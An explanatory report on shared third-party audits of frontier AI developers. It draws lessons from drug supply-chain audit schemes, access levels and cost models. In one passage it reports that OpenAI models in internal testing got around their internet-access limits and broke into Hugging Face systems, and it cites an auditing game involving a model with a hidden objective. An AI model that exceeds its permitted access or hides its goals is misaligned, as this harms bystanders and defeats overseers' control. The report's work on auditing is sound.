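# Shared third-party audits of frontier AI developers: evidence from drug supply chains and other industries

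## Audit sharing and the assessment of frontier AI

A shared audit is a single check of an organisation that produces a report for several customers or authorities, each of which might otherwise have sent its own inspectors. Drug companies share audits of their suppliers of ingredients, packaging and services, and drug regulators accept one another's factory inspections. There is so far no similarly organised system for frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability.

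The two industries nonetheless share a problem. Many parties depend on one supplier, none of them can check it fully alone, and repeated checks burden everyone. Rx-360's *Strengthening Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Oversight Through Third-Party Auditing* (2026), a brief for legislators from a nonprofit consortium that arranges supplier audits, describes the drug industry's version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not audit every firm in the chain, so manufacturers are responsible for the suppliers they choose, and one supplier may host dozens of similar inspections for different customers. Rx-360 has a service to sell and gives no count to support "dozens", but it is clear why inspections multiply when each customer has a reason to visit.

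A bank or hospital that builds on a frontier model is less able to check its supplier than a drug maker is. It can test the model's answers, but it cannot see the training data, the developer's internal safety results or unreleased versions of the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that developers have good reason to keep much of this confidential, and propose that enterprises and government agencies use shared, independent assessments instead of each attempting its own. If every customer audited the developer separately, each audit would take up the developer's staff time and add a risk of leaks.

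### Audits, evaluations and the bodies that carry them out

Auditors classify audits by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself, and in a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the customer nor the supplier does the checking. *Learn the Basics*, an archived guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that a third party has no interest in the transactions between the other two. Few hired auditors strictly meet that condition, because an auditor who depends on audit fees has an interest in winning the next contract. The guide also puts government in a separate category because of its role in regulatory requirements.

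An audit is a systematic check of an organisation against a standard or against its own claims. An evaluation measures some property of a model, such as whether it can write working attack code. Brundage and colleagues also use "evaluation" for measurements of organisations, and keep "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true; an audit in their scheme involves both. Auditing a developer is like inspecting a factory, while evaluating its model is like testing a sample of what the factory makes, which gives only limited evidence about the next batch.

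Brundage and colleagues call the corresponding mistake in AI an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one of its parts. Auditors may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. The developer may change a filter or give the system new tools after the test. Components that are safe individually may be unsafe together. A developer may also defend its public product well but poorly protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models in internal testing got around their limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Tests limited to the company's released products would not have covered the models responsible.

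Four prominent outside organisations test frontier models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, studies how far models can act on their own. Apollo Research focuses on deception by models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, publishes more about its methods than most official testers do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has fewer resources. Both government bodies have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found problems that the developers then fixed. Most of this work is evaluation, and Charnock and colleagues observe that third parties still typically test a model through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send it requests, without access to the developer's live internal systems.

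### Three ways of sharing

In a joint audit, several customers commission one audit together and split the cost. Rx-360's *Audit FAQ* describes how the consortium confidentially matches these sponsors so that the supplier hosts one visit instead of several. The sponsors can give input before the audit.

A customer may instead buy a licence to read an existing report, which is quick and cheap. CPHI Online's *Rx-360 Makes Available Additional Supplier Audit Reports for Purchase* lists a fee of $2,500 for members and $5,000 for others, with access subject to the supplier's permission. This trade notice is undated, so its prices may be old. But the licensee has to accept a scope, a checklist and a date that somebody else chose.

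Authorities share inspections through reliance or mutual recognition. Reliance means using another party's audit or inspection in one's own decision while remaining responsible for that decision. Under mutual recognition, which goes further, authorities formally agree to accept one another's inspections as equivalent to their own, as the European Union and the United States have done for drug factories.

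Private customers also practise reliance. A drug maker that reads a shared report still decides for itself whether to buy from the supplier. Rx-360 allows for this by having its auditors mark each finding only as "Potentially Critical" or "Other", and each customer then grades the findings by its own procedures. Parties to a mutual recognition agreement come closer to sharing the conclusion as well as the evidence, at least on whether a factory meets the rules. Anyone designing a shared audit of an AI developer would have to choose between a detailed report that a bank and a hospital can interpret differently and a pass-or-fail result that means the same to both.

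### From drug suppliers to AI developers

The AI developer corresponds to the supplier of a drug ingredient, since each is the auditee, the organisation under audit. The drug maker has several counterparts. The closest is the deployer, an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own products or work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage, whose institute AVERI promotes such audits, also expects demand from insurers, who could make an audit a condition of cover, and from investors wary of unknown risks. Governments are both buyers of AI systems and regulators.

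Frontier AI differs from drug supply chains in several ways, starting with what companies are required to do. A drug maker has to qualify its suppliers, so it will pay for an audit whether or not it can share one. Brundage and colleagues describe the standard of care for companies that deploy frontier AI as unsettled, so a deployer that doesn't check its developer may be imprudent without clearly breaking a rule.

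Bargaining power also differs between the drug industry and frontier AI. Rx-360 is concerned about drug makers who audit a small supplier and then use the findings to negotiate on price. Frontier developers are few and large, and they largely decide what outsiders can see. A developer can easily refuse one deployer that asks for access, but it might find it harder to refuse a hundred deployers, or a handful of insurers, asking together. Commissioning audits jointly could therefore help outsiders gain access, whether or not it saves them money.

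The people harmed by a frontier AI developer's failures may not be its customers. A bad ingredient reaches patients through the drug maker's own product, so the drug maker has a strong reason to look for it. The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, came from models that OpenAI was running internally, not through a product that Hugging Face had bought. Customers who commission an audit will ask about the product they use, and nobody will represent the interests of bystanders unless a regulator or an insurer does.

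Drug auditors also have firmer standards to work from. They check plants against good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of legally backed quality rules, whereas AI auditors have the developers' own safety policies, some recent laws, and practices that Brundage and colleagues called nascent in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the system. This matters most for the licensed report, which always describes an earlier audit.

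### What auditors can see

How much auditors can establish depends on what the developer lets them examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

With black-box access, auditors send the system inputs and study its outputs. They can run standard test sets and try by hand to provoke bad behaviour, but there are so many possible inputs that they can easily miss rare failures. Grey-box access also shows them some of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). White-box access gives auditors the whole system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change would affect the output). They can then search for weaknesses far more efficiently, and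 they can fine-tune the model (train it further) to check for hidden harmful abilities.

Outside-the-box access covers contextual information, namely source code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. It is separate from the levels of access to the model itself. Auditors use it to trace faults to particular decisions and to direct their tests at what the developer left out. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. An auditor serving many customers and several rival developers would especially need this arrangement.

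Later authors define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a company holds when it runs another firm's model. Someone who licenses a report on a "grey-box audit" therefore learns little about the auditor's access unless the auditor defines the term.

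Auditors also need data and computing power as well as access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how deep into a model it could see. For estimating a gap in how a classifier treated two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. For catching a developer passing off a false response as the model's own, access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, access to a first hidden layer was crucial, and data and computing power helped modestly. The audited models were small classifiers and four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. Sponsors who share an audit can pool their money to buy more queries and computing power,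 but only the developer can grant access.

### What auditors take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they give and how much the auditors still have to assume. The cost figures are the paper's own estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time | What the auditors see | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
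|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, and a limited amount of internal information | The company's statements, largely at face value | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
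| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or has broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

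The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most at present. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding doesn't show whether the company follows its own written procedures. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get, and interview staff about how the company actually makes decisions. They can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, though probably not a determined fraud. AAL-3 addresses most concealment, partly by accounting for the company's computing power so that auditors would notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat wherever it can, as parties to an arms-control treaty might assume of each other.

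The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if investment began soon. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has since worked as an embedded evaluator, with access closer to an employee's, for three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI, far less than the months AAL-2 requires.

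### Cost and rigour

Audit sharing could make the assessment of AI developers cheaper or better without doing both, so its effects on cost and quality are separate questions.

A shared audit reduces costs if its total cost is lower than that of the separate audits it replaces, with the same scope and assurance level. Both totals should include the auditors' fees, the developer's staff time, any work of coordinating sponsors, and the hours each user spends reading reports and filling their gaps. A lower bill for each sponsor does not necessarily mean that total costs have fallen, since the audit may have become less thorough or the developer may be carrying more of the expense.

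By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, ten deployers that each bought an AAL-1 audit would spend $3 million to $6 million in total, while a single AAL-2 audit shared among them might cost about $1 million. This comparison overstates the savings from sharing because most deployers don't currently buy such audits. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from developers generally fund today's AI assessors. Sharing replaces an audit that a drug maker would have had to arrange anyway, whereas most deployers would be paying for one for the first time. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a hundred deployers would each contribute $10,000 to an audit that none would buy alone.

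The rigour of a shared audit should be tested against faults known to exist, whether from a later accident, from an independent re-inspection or because investigators planted them. Investigators can then compare the share of these faults that the shared audit catches and reports with the share caught and reported by all the separate audits together. Comparing it with only one separate audit would be too easy a test, since ten mediocre auditors may together notice what one good auditor misses. The number of findings is a poor measure of rigour because a long list may reflect either a careful auditor or a bad supplier. Audits can also take place without having much effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour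 much.

An assurance level records the effort and access that went into an audit, so it serves as a proxy for rigour when the true faults are unknown. When faults are planted, auditors can be measured directly by what they find. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game that used a model with a hidden objective. The team with access to the weights and training data uncovered the objective, and the team limited to API access did not. A single game cannot quantify the value of access.

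## Programme rules: how drug companies share supplier audits

Drug makers and their suppliers set up Rx-360 in 2009, a year after contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, killed 81 people. According to Rx-360's own history, the consortium began with a 2008 meeting between industry executives and Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre. In July 2010 the consortium's lawyers asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whether two planned audit programmes would raise antitrust concerns. They attached draft contracts, a questionnaire and a report template, which show how the founders intended a shared audit to work.

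Heparin was one of several cases behind the plan. Lewers and Blenkinsop (2010), in *Rx-360 Audit Programs*, also cited the deaths of 67 people in Panama and 103 in Haiti from glycerin adulterated with diethylene glycol, an antifreeze ingredient. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had estimated that the FDA inspected about 8% of foreign drug plants a year and would need more than 13 years to inspect each plant once.

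Drug makers' own audits were unevenly spread. One manufacturer might buy from hundreds or even thousands of sites and visit most of them once every several years. Some suppliers still hosted one customer after another, while those that sold small quantities to each customer might seldom be audited. They could also refuse an audit, because hosting it might cost them more than the business was worth. Lewers and Blenkinsop conceded in a footnote that US rules did not strictly require the drug maker to visit, since it could test every incoming lot instead.

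Sharing audits directly reduces the burden on suppliers that many customers want to audit. It helps with rarely audited suppliers only if their small customers, none of whom would pay for an audit alone, can find one another and the supplier agrees to be audited. Most deployers of a frontier model are small customers in this sense.

Some people in the industry had doubts from the start. Steven Niedelman, a consultant at the law firm Crowell & Moring, told a conference that companies needed to understand what they were getting and verify it, according to FDAnews' *Rx-360 Receives Mixed Reviews on Plan to Share Drug Industry Audits* (2009).

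### A joint audit, step by step

Under the 2010 plan, a joint audit begins when a member asks the consortium's secretariat, originally a law firm, to have a particular supplier audited. The secretariat asks the other members if they want to co-sponsor the audit, and does not tell sponsors who the other sponsors are. The audit can go ahead with only one sponsor.

The secretariat then gives the supplier the sponsors' names. The supplier may refuse the audit, as it could refuse one by any single customer, or exclude individual sponsors without giving a reason. Lewers and Blenkinsop expected suppliers to exclude mainly potential competitors. In frontier AI, some of the largest deployers also build their own models, so a developer with the same right could exclude the sponsors who know most about the technology.

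Rx-360 hires outside firms to do the audits. Interested firms register, and a working group of members checks them against minimum requirements. Each auditor needs a science degree or equivalent experience, five years' work under good manufacturing practice (GMP), and a record of at least five audits of the relevant kind, with at least three in the past twelve months. The working group then compares bids for bundles of audits in one region, weighing cost and experience. Audit firms cannot join the consortium, which keeps them off the committee that awards the work.

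The chosen auditor sends the supplier a questionnaire of more than 100 questions. One is whether the supplier would refuse to let Rx-360 audit any part of its plant, systems or documentation, and why. The auditor uses the answers to draft an audit plan, which the supplier must agree to. The question about refusals would be worth putting to AI developers too, but everyone who uses the report should see the answer. Rx-360's 2010 template attaches the audit plan, the completed checklists and the auditors' CVs, but not the questionnaire, so a reader might never learn what the supplier had put off limits.

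After the visit, the auditor grades each finding as "critical" or "other". A critical finding is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that indicates a system failure that has produced a harmful product or creates a significant risk of one. It also covers threats to a product's safety, identity, strength or purity. The auditor must explain the danger, and the sponsors hear of a critical finding immediately, before the draft report is ready. The auditor may judge that several minor faults add up to a critical finding, and Lewers and Blenkinsop expected reasonable people to disagree about such cases.

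The supplier can contest any finding or its grade. A majority of the sponsors settles the dispute for the final report, but an outvoted sponsor can still treat the finding as critical for its own purposes. Companies that buy the report later get the majority's version. Sponsors also have a stake in the outcome, since a critical finding against a supplier they depend on could interrupt their own production.

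The supplier next writes a corrective and preventive action (CAPA) plan, which the auditor and a majority of sponsors must accept. Individual sponsors may ask the supplier for more. If there are critical findings, the secretariat appoints a lead sponsor, normally the member that first asked for the audit, to check that the supplier corrects them. For other findings, the supplier reports its own progress. To save money, the programme planned to bring the auditor back only in select cases, so a customer or the supplier itself would usually confirm that a fault had been fixed.

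Follow-up has since moved to Rx-360's staff. According to Rx-360's current FAQ, the consortium manages the corrective and preventive action (CAPA) process to completion, and sponsors cannot remove it or transfer it to someone else.

Other members can buy the finished report if the supplier agrees. The draft contract said that the supplier should not unreasonably withhold or delay its consent to additional readers. The current FAQ has no such condition. It states that Rx-360 will license a report to a company only if the supplier permits its release to that company.

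### Sharing reports that already exist

The second programme covered audits that members had already carried out themselves. The supplier listed the reports it was willing to share, and the secretariat asked each report's original sponsor for consent. If the sponsor agreed, the supplier blacked out competitively sensitive information and named the members who could read the report. The sponsor then made its own redactions, which had to include its name, the names of its staff and the brand names of its products. The secretariat checked the redactions and put the report in a database. The permitted members could read it there for up to 48 months from the date of the audit, but they could not see who else had access.

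Either party could remove anything it considered sensitive, as long as the cuts did not materially alter the findings. If the supplier's cuts changed the conclusions a reader might draw, the sponsor was supposed to withhold the report. The secretariat reviewed the report for antitrust purposes, so accuracy depended largely on the sponsor, which had little to gain from carefully comparing the original and edited versions.

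A supplier's choice of which reports to share could mislead readers more than the redactions. A supplier with five audits, one of them bad, could share only the other four. The draft contract required the supplier to state that it did not know a shared report to be unreliable or materially misleading, but four accurate reports can still give too good an impression if the fifth is withheld. In a joint audit, the sponsors commission the work before anyone knows the result, so they receive the bad reports too. A frontier developer that decides which outside evaluations to release after seeing the results can also withhold the bad ones.

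Wechsler (2014), in *Supplier Audit Program Marks Progress*, found that the sharing programme had developed more slowly than the joint audits because drug makers and suppliers felt proprietary about their reports, even with redaction. Even so, more than 200 audits were available by then. According to the Rx-360 FAQ, the library now consists of reports from audits that Rx-360 itself carried out. Licensing these reports appears to have replaced the exchange of members' private audits.

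The 48-month limit has gone too, so reports now stay on sale indefinitely with the audit date attached. Each customer applies its own rules to decide whether a report is too old. Rx-360 tries to repeat audits at the usual intervals but depends on sponsors to pay for them. A library of AI audits would need to withdraw or flag a report whenever the developer changed the system.

### Why FTC staff did not object

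Competitors who exchange information about a common supplier risk violating antitrust law, mainly by learning one another's costs and volumes or by agreeing, openly or not, to boycott the supplier.

In September 2010 the FTC announced that its staff had no present intention of recommending a challenge to either programme (FTC, 2010). The staff thought that the programmes did not require members to exchange competitively significant information, limited members' ability to use them to restrict competition, and protected suppliers from coordinated misuse. It also expected the programmes to improve efficiency, quality and safety. Such staff opinions do not bind the Commission, the courts or private parties.

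The boycott problem is harder, and the consortium addressed it mainly by leaving every purchasing decision to the individual member. Lewers and Blenkinsop promised that Rx-360 "will not approve or disqualify any supplier" and that each member would use the findings independently. The report template opens with a page on which each sponsor enters its own verdict on the supplier, and Rx-360 keeps no copy of that page. The consortium's antitrust rules also forbid members to agree on prices "whether seriously or in jest". Participation is voluntary, and members may still do their own audits.

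For an AI scheme, the opinion is most useful as a guide to design. A scheme would resemble what the staff considered if a group of deployers paid for one set of findings and each then decided separately whether to keep using the model, but not if the group agreed to drop any developer that failed the audit.

A drawback of leaving the decision to each member is that a supplier with critical findings can keep selling to anyone who chooses to buy. The draft contract let Rx-360 share the report only with approved members and, in certain circumstances, with government authorities. It did not require anyone to warn the supplier's other customers. A similar arrangement for AI would need a way for serious findings to reach a regulator, because the people at risk may not be customers.

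### European rules on relying on an outside audit

The European Union is stricter about audits of active ingredients. A drug maker with a manufacturing authorisation must verify that its suppliers follow GMP. It may do this itself or contract another body to do it, but it remains responsible either way. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* explains that regulators' inspection reports and GMP certificates can help a company decide which suppliers to audit first, but cannot on their own fulfil its legal duty. European regulators accept certain foreign authorities' inspections in their own work, but do not let drug makers substitute those inspections for an audit.

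For a third-party audit to be acceptable, the drug maker must evaluate the auditor beforehand, all parties must know that inspectors can ask for the report, and the parties must declare conflicts of interest. RQA's *EMA* (2025), a notice from the Research Quality Association, reproduces the agency's examples of conflicts, which include family or financial links to the supplier, earlier employment there, a bonus for a successful outcome, and commercial gain from selling the audit report, particularly where several manufacturers share it. Such a conflict does not disqualify the audit, but the auditor or contracting company must document how it might affect the work and how the assessment remains sound.

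The drug maker's Qualified Person, who certifies each batch before it goes on sale, makes the final judgement. Their written assessment of the audit has to cover the contract, the scope and length of the visit, the auditors' competence, the planned frequency of audits, the corrective and preventive actions, and any conflicts of interest. Every company that shares the audit has to do its own assessment, which takes substantial work.

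The agency's answer on joint audits describes drug makers that contracted the auditor together, signed before the audit, and can show that its scope covers the ingredients they all buy. *Questions and answers on how should third party audit(s) be reflected* (EMA, 2025) adds that a drug maker which does not perform the audit itself should be the party that gives the contract, and that the same principles apply when drug makers share reports. A company that licenses a report two years after the audit cannot have signed beforehand, and the agency does not explain how it could comply. A cautious drug maker might therefore use the licensed report only as supporting evidence.

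In *EMA Q&A Third-Party Oversight*, a Portuguese slide presentation, Machado (2025) says that a company using a third-party audit it did not commission should demand the full report, check that the scope clearly includes the relevant product or process, and follow the corrective and preventive action (CAPA) plan until it closes. A summary or a certificate alone is not acceptable.

AI deployers could adopt the rule about signing first without any legislation, and so keep a developer from offering them only its favourable reports.

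### Certification and other audit groups

EXCiPACT, a certification scheme for suppliers of excipients (the inactive ingredients of a medicine, such as fillers), gives a verdict on the supplier, which Rx-360 does not. According to GMP Compliance's *EXCiPACT*, a group of industry associations started the scheme in 2010, and it issued its first two certificates in 2013. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. CHEManager's *The EXCiPACT Certification Scheme* lists what regulators require before drug makers may use such certification: a standard that suits excipient suppliers, demonstrably competent auditors, and a certification body that conforms to ISO 17021, the international standard for such bodies. An independent observer also watches auditors at work before EXCiPACT registers them, according to CPHI Online's *A&C American Chemicals Received EXCiPACT Certification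 as Pharmaceutical Excipient Supplier*. Customers receive the audit report and any CAPA plan along with the certificate, but the CHEManager article says the scheme may not replace all of their own audits. A similar scheme for frontier AI would be limited because a certificate is only as informative as the standard behind it.

The Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients Committee (APIC), a European trade body whose members make active ingredients, runs an audit programme in which APIC-certified auditors check plants against ICH Q7, the international GMP guide for active ingredients. APIC was an observer at Rx-360 in 2010, and Rx-360 planned to base its own audit guideline for such plants on ICH Q7, with added questions about mad cow disease and related infections. Audits under the two programmes should therefore check many of the same things, which makes their reports easier to compare, but auditors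 who follow the same guide may also miss what it leaves out. Machado names three other groups of drug companies that share audits of common suppliers: the ISO Group, the Joint Audit Venture and GIF, an Italian group.

### Volumes, prices and savings

In 2014, five years after its launch, Rx-360 was conducting only about 25 to 30 joint audits a year. Martin VanTrieste of Amgen, its founding chair, told Wechsler that the goal was more than 100 in the coming year and that thousands of suppliers could benefit, "but we're not close to that". Some suppliers worried that joint audits would hurt their relations with customers, and leading manufacturers were reluctant to stop doing their own audits.

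Tax filings give a longer record, though of revenue rather than audits. ProPublica's *Rx 360 International Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Consortium* lists revenue of $774,000 in 2011. Revenue was between $1.3 million and $2 million in every full financial year from 2012 to 2020, and had risen to nearly $5 million by 2024. The rise followed an expansion that Rx-360 (2020) announced in August 2020, when it introduced remote audits, promoted audits with a single sponsor and let suppliers sponsor audits too. The filings cannot show which of these changes, if any, increased revenue.

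Siviq's *Rx-360 International Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Consortium* breaks down the 2024 filing, in which licence fees brought in $2,658,200, more than half of all revenue. At the current prices of $2,500 to $5,000, that would be about 530 to 1,060 licences, but the estimate is rough because members can also pay with credits. The filing lists $490,000 of foreign audit spending, split between Europe, East Asia and the Pacific, and Canada and Mexico, with none in South Asia, although India is a major source of drug ingredients. Rx-360 may have paid for Indian audits through firms based elsewhere, but the figures give little support to its claim of better visibility into high-risk regions.

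Membership costs extra. Rx-360's *Join Our International Consortium in Protecting Patient Safety* (2026) lists annual dues of $34,761 for large manufacturers, $13,925 for smaller ones and contract manufacturers, and $6,957 for suppliers and companies with no product on sale yet. A large manufacturer would have to license 14 reports a year to recover its dues through the member discount alone. Members who sponsor audits can also earn dollar-for-dollar credits, according to Rx-360's *Joint Audit Program Overview* (2025). The price of sponsoring an audit depends on its scope and the number of co-sponsors. Rx-360 does not include it in its published price list, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a sponsor saves compared with sending its own auditor.

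The most detailed figures on savings come from a case study that Rx-360 (2024) published for an anonymous supplier. Customers licensed 85 reports on the supplier's sites in 2023. The supplier estimated that this saved it $425,000, assuming each licence replaced an audit that would have cost $5,000 to host. One site calculated that it saved 57 working days in a year, based on 17 licences plus the original sponsors, with three employees for each visit.

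These figures probably overstate the saving. Another of the supplier's sites still hosted about 30 customer audits a year and could not take many more, and the Rx-360 report satisfied customers who could not get a place on its schedule. For those customers, the licence provided some information they would otherwise have lacked, but it did not replace a visit, because the site would not have hosted one. Sharing also created extra work. One site described a fair amount of back-and-forth to satisfy individual sponsors' requests for detail, and at another a co-sponsor tried to widen the scope a week before the audit.

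| Period | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 34 members: 20 drug manufacturers and 14 suppliers | Rx-360's own list, in Lewers and Blenkinsop |
| 2014 | 25–30 joint audits a year; more than 200 shared reports | Trade press (Wechsler) |
| 2011, 2020, 2024 | Revenue of $0.77 million, $1.80 million and $4.97 million | Tax filings (ProPublica) |
| 2023 | 85 licences and $425,000 saved at one supplier | Scheme's own claim, from an anonymous supplier's estimate |
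| 2024 | $2.66 million in licence fees; $0.37 million in sponsored audit fees; $0.80 million paid to auditors | Tax filing (Siviq) |
| 2026 | Dues of $6,957 to $34,761 | Rx-360's own price list |

Rx-360's membership has since passed 130, according to its own *Media Kit* (2026). EXCiPACT's growth is harder to track, but it had certified ten suppliers by about 2014, and EXCiPACT (2019) reported its hundredth certificate in December 2019. None of these schemes' figures measures how many faults the audits caught or missed.

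### How independent the audits are

Rx-360 told legislators in 2026 that its auditors give unbiased assessments and that its audits are "decoupled from commercial negotiations". These are third-party audits in the ordinary sense, but the auditor's freedom from pressure depends on who pays, who chooses the auditor and what powers the supplier has.

Sponsors officially pay for the audits, and the supplier hosts them free of charge. In 2024, however, sponsored audit fees of $366,476 covered less than half of the $797,065 that Rx-360 paid its auditors, so licences and dues must have made up much of the difference. Credits may have reduced the fees that sponsors paid in cash. Every licence needs the supplier's permission, so Rx-360's largest source of income depends on the goodwill of the companies it audits. The European Medicines Agency's warning about gain from selling reports closely fits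 this arrangement. Rx-360's nonprofit status does not remove the incentive to soften findings, though there is no public evidence that it has ever done so, and the audit firms earn their fees from doing audits.

In some cases a supplier may now hire and pay an outside firm to audit its site. A European drug maker could hardly present such an audit of an active ingredient as its own, because the agency expects the drug maker to hire the auditor.

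Rx-360 has changed how it selects auditors several times. In 2010 it planned to use several firms. By 2014 it had chosen one, the standards and certification company BSI, after a tender that considered more than a dozen others (BSI, 2014). The 2020 expansion brought the number to four, and Rx-360 now invites sponsors to select an auditor that "fits your needs". Competition between firms can protect sponsors from complacent auditors, but it can also reward the firm that is cheapest or easiest to deal with. The published FAQ does not explain who picks the auditor when the supplier pays.

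The supplier has the most power before the audit begins and after it ends. It can refuse the audit, exclude sponsors and reject parts of the audit plan, and later it can decide who may license the report. In the 2024 case study, one site also reviewed the report before the sponsors saw it and corrected what it called mistakes and inaccuracies. Such fact-checking improves a report, but sponsors would need to see both versions to know that the site had corrected only errors.

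It has less power in between, since under the 2010 rules it cannot outvote the sponsors on a disputed finding or delay news of a critical one. The customers also control the consortium. According to Siviq, the bylaws give about 65% of board seats to large manufacturers, 10% to small or contract manufacturers and 25% to suppliers. That leaves no seats reserved for patients or regulators, although the current chief executive came from the FDA.

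A frontier developer would start with more bargaining power than most ingredient suppliers, so an AI scheme that copied all of these rights would give the developer a great deal of control over who learns what. The right to approve each reader is the easiest to change. Sponsors could require the developer to agree, before the audit starts, that any qualified deployer, insurer or regulator may obtain the report on the same terms. The developer could still redact trade secrets, but it could no longer stop the sale of a report because it disliked the findings.

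## Theory: what sharing saves and what it misses

Rx-360's published figures cannot settle whether sharing is worthwhile, but a simple model at least shows which numbers matter.

Suppose B customers each send an auditor to the same supplier. Each customer pays an audit fee a, and each visit costs the supplier h in staff time and preparation, so separate audits cost B(a + h). If the customers instead share one audit, it costs A, including the cost of coordinating the sponsors. The supplier hosts a single visit, and each customer spends r on reading the report and checking whatever it leaves out, so the total is A + h + Br. Sharing is cheaper whenever A is less than B(a − r) + (B − 1)h.

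This example uses invented figures for ten deployers of one AI model. A separate audit costs $200,000 in fees and $100,000 in the developer's time, and each deployer spends $20,000 reviewing a shared report. The developer's cost of hosting an audit rises in proportion to the audit's depth, because a deeper audit means more interviews and documents to prepare.

| Arrangement | Audit fees | Deployers' reviews | Developer's hosting | Total |
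|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate audits | $2,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| One shared audit, same depth | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| One shared audit, four times as deep | $800,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| One shared audit, same total cost | $1,867,000 | $200,000 | $933,000 | $3,000,000 |

For the same total spending, the shared audit could be 9.3 times as deep. In general, this multiple is B(1 − r/(a + h)), which is close to the number of customers when reviewing the report is cheap. If each deployer still had to do $150,000 of its own checking, the multiple would fall to five.

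If the whole saving went to a deeper audit, the developer would have little reason to agree, since its costs would fall by only 7%. The audit that is four times as deep would probably be easier to agree on, because it cuts the developer's costs by 60% and the deployers' by half.

All of this assumes that the ten deployers would otherwise have commissioned their own audits. If only one would have, sharing raises total spending from $300,000 to $500,000 for an audit of the same depth, although ten deployers learn the findings instead of one. With these figures, sharing saves money if at least two of the ten would have paid for an audit anyway.

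### How many defects get through

Ten separate audits also provide ten chances to notice a defect. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of catching a given defect, and one auditor's miss doesn't affect the chance that another misses it. The chance that all ten miss it is then 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. But if the customers keep their findings private, each still has a 70% chance of not learning about the defect. One shared audit with a 60% chance of catching the defect would inform all ten customers 60% of the time and none of them otherwise.

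A deployer deciding whether to use the model is better off with the shared audit, which misses the defect 40% of the time, than with its own audit, which misses it 70% of the time. Bystanders may be better off with the ten separate audits, because they are safe if even one customer finds the defect and persuades the developer to fix it. Customers could get both benefits by auditing separately and pooling their findings, but they would save no money on audits.

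The 60% figure is arbitrary, but the cost model gives one way to judge it. If extra work within one audit were as productive as extra separate audits, an audit 2.6 times as deep would find 60% of defects, and the audit that is 9.3 times as deep would miss only 3.6%. One team working nine times as long would probably miss more, since it might start with a mistaken idea of where to look and never correct it.

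Hiring a second team is the obvious remedy. Two independent shared audits that each catch 60% of defects would together miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. They may not be independent, however. Suppose that a share c of defects lies in a common blind spot, where every auditor using the same method, standard or information would miss them. Adding auditors does nothing for these defects. Each auditor catches any other defect with probability q, so k auditors all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k. The overall miss rate is therefore

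c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^k

If two audits share a blind spot that hides 20% of problems, and each catches 60% of the rest, together they miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16, or 32.8%, of all problems. That is about twice the 16% that two independent audits would miss.

| Number of audits (q = 60%) | No blind spot | 10% blind spot | 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 46.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 24.4% | 32.8% |
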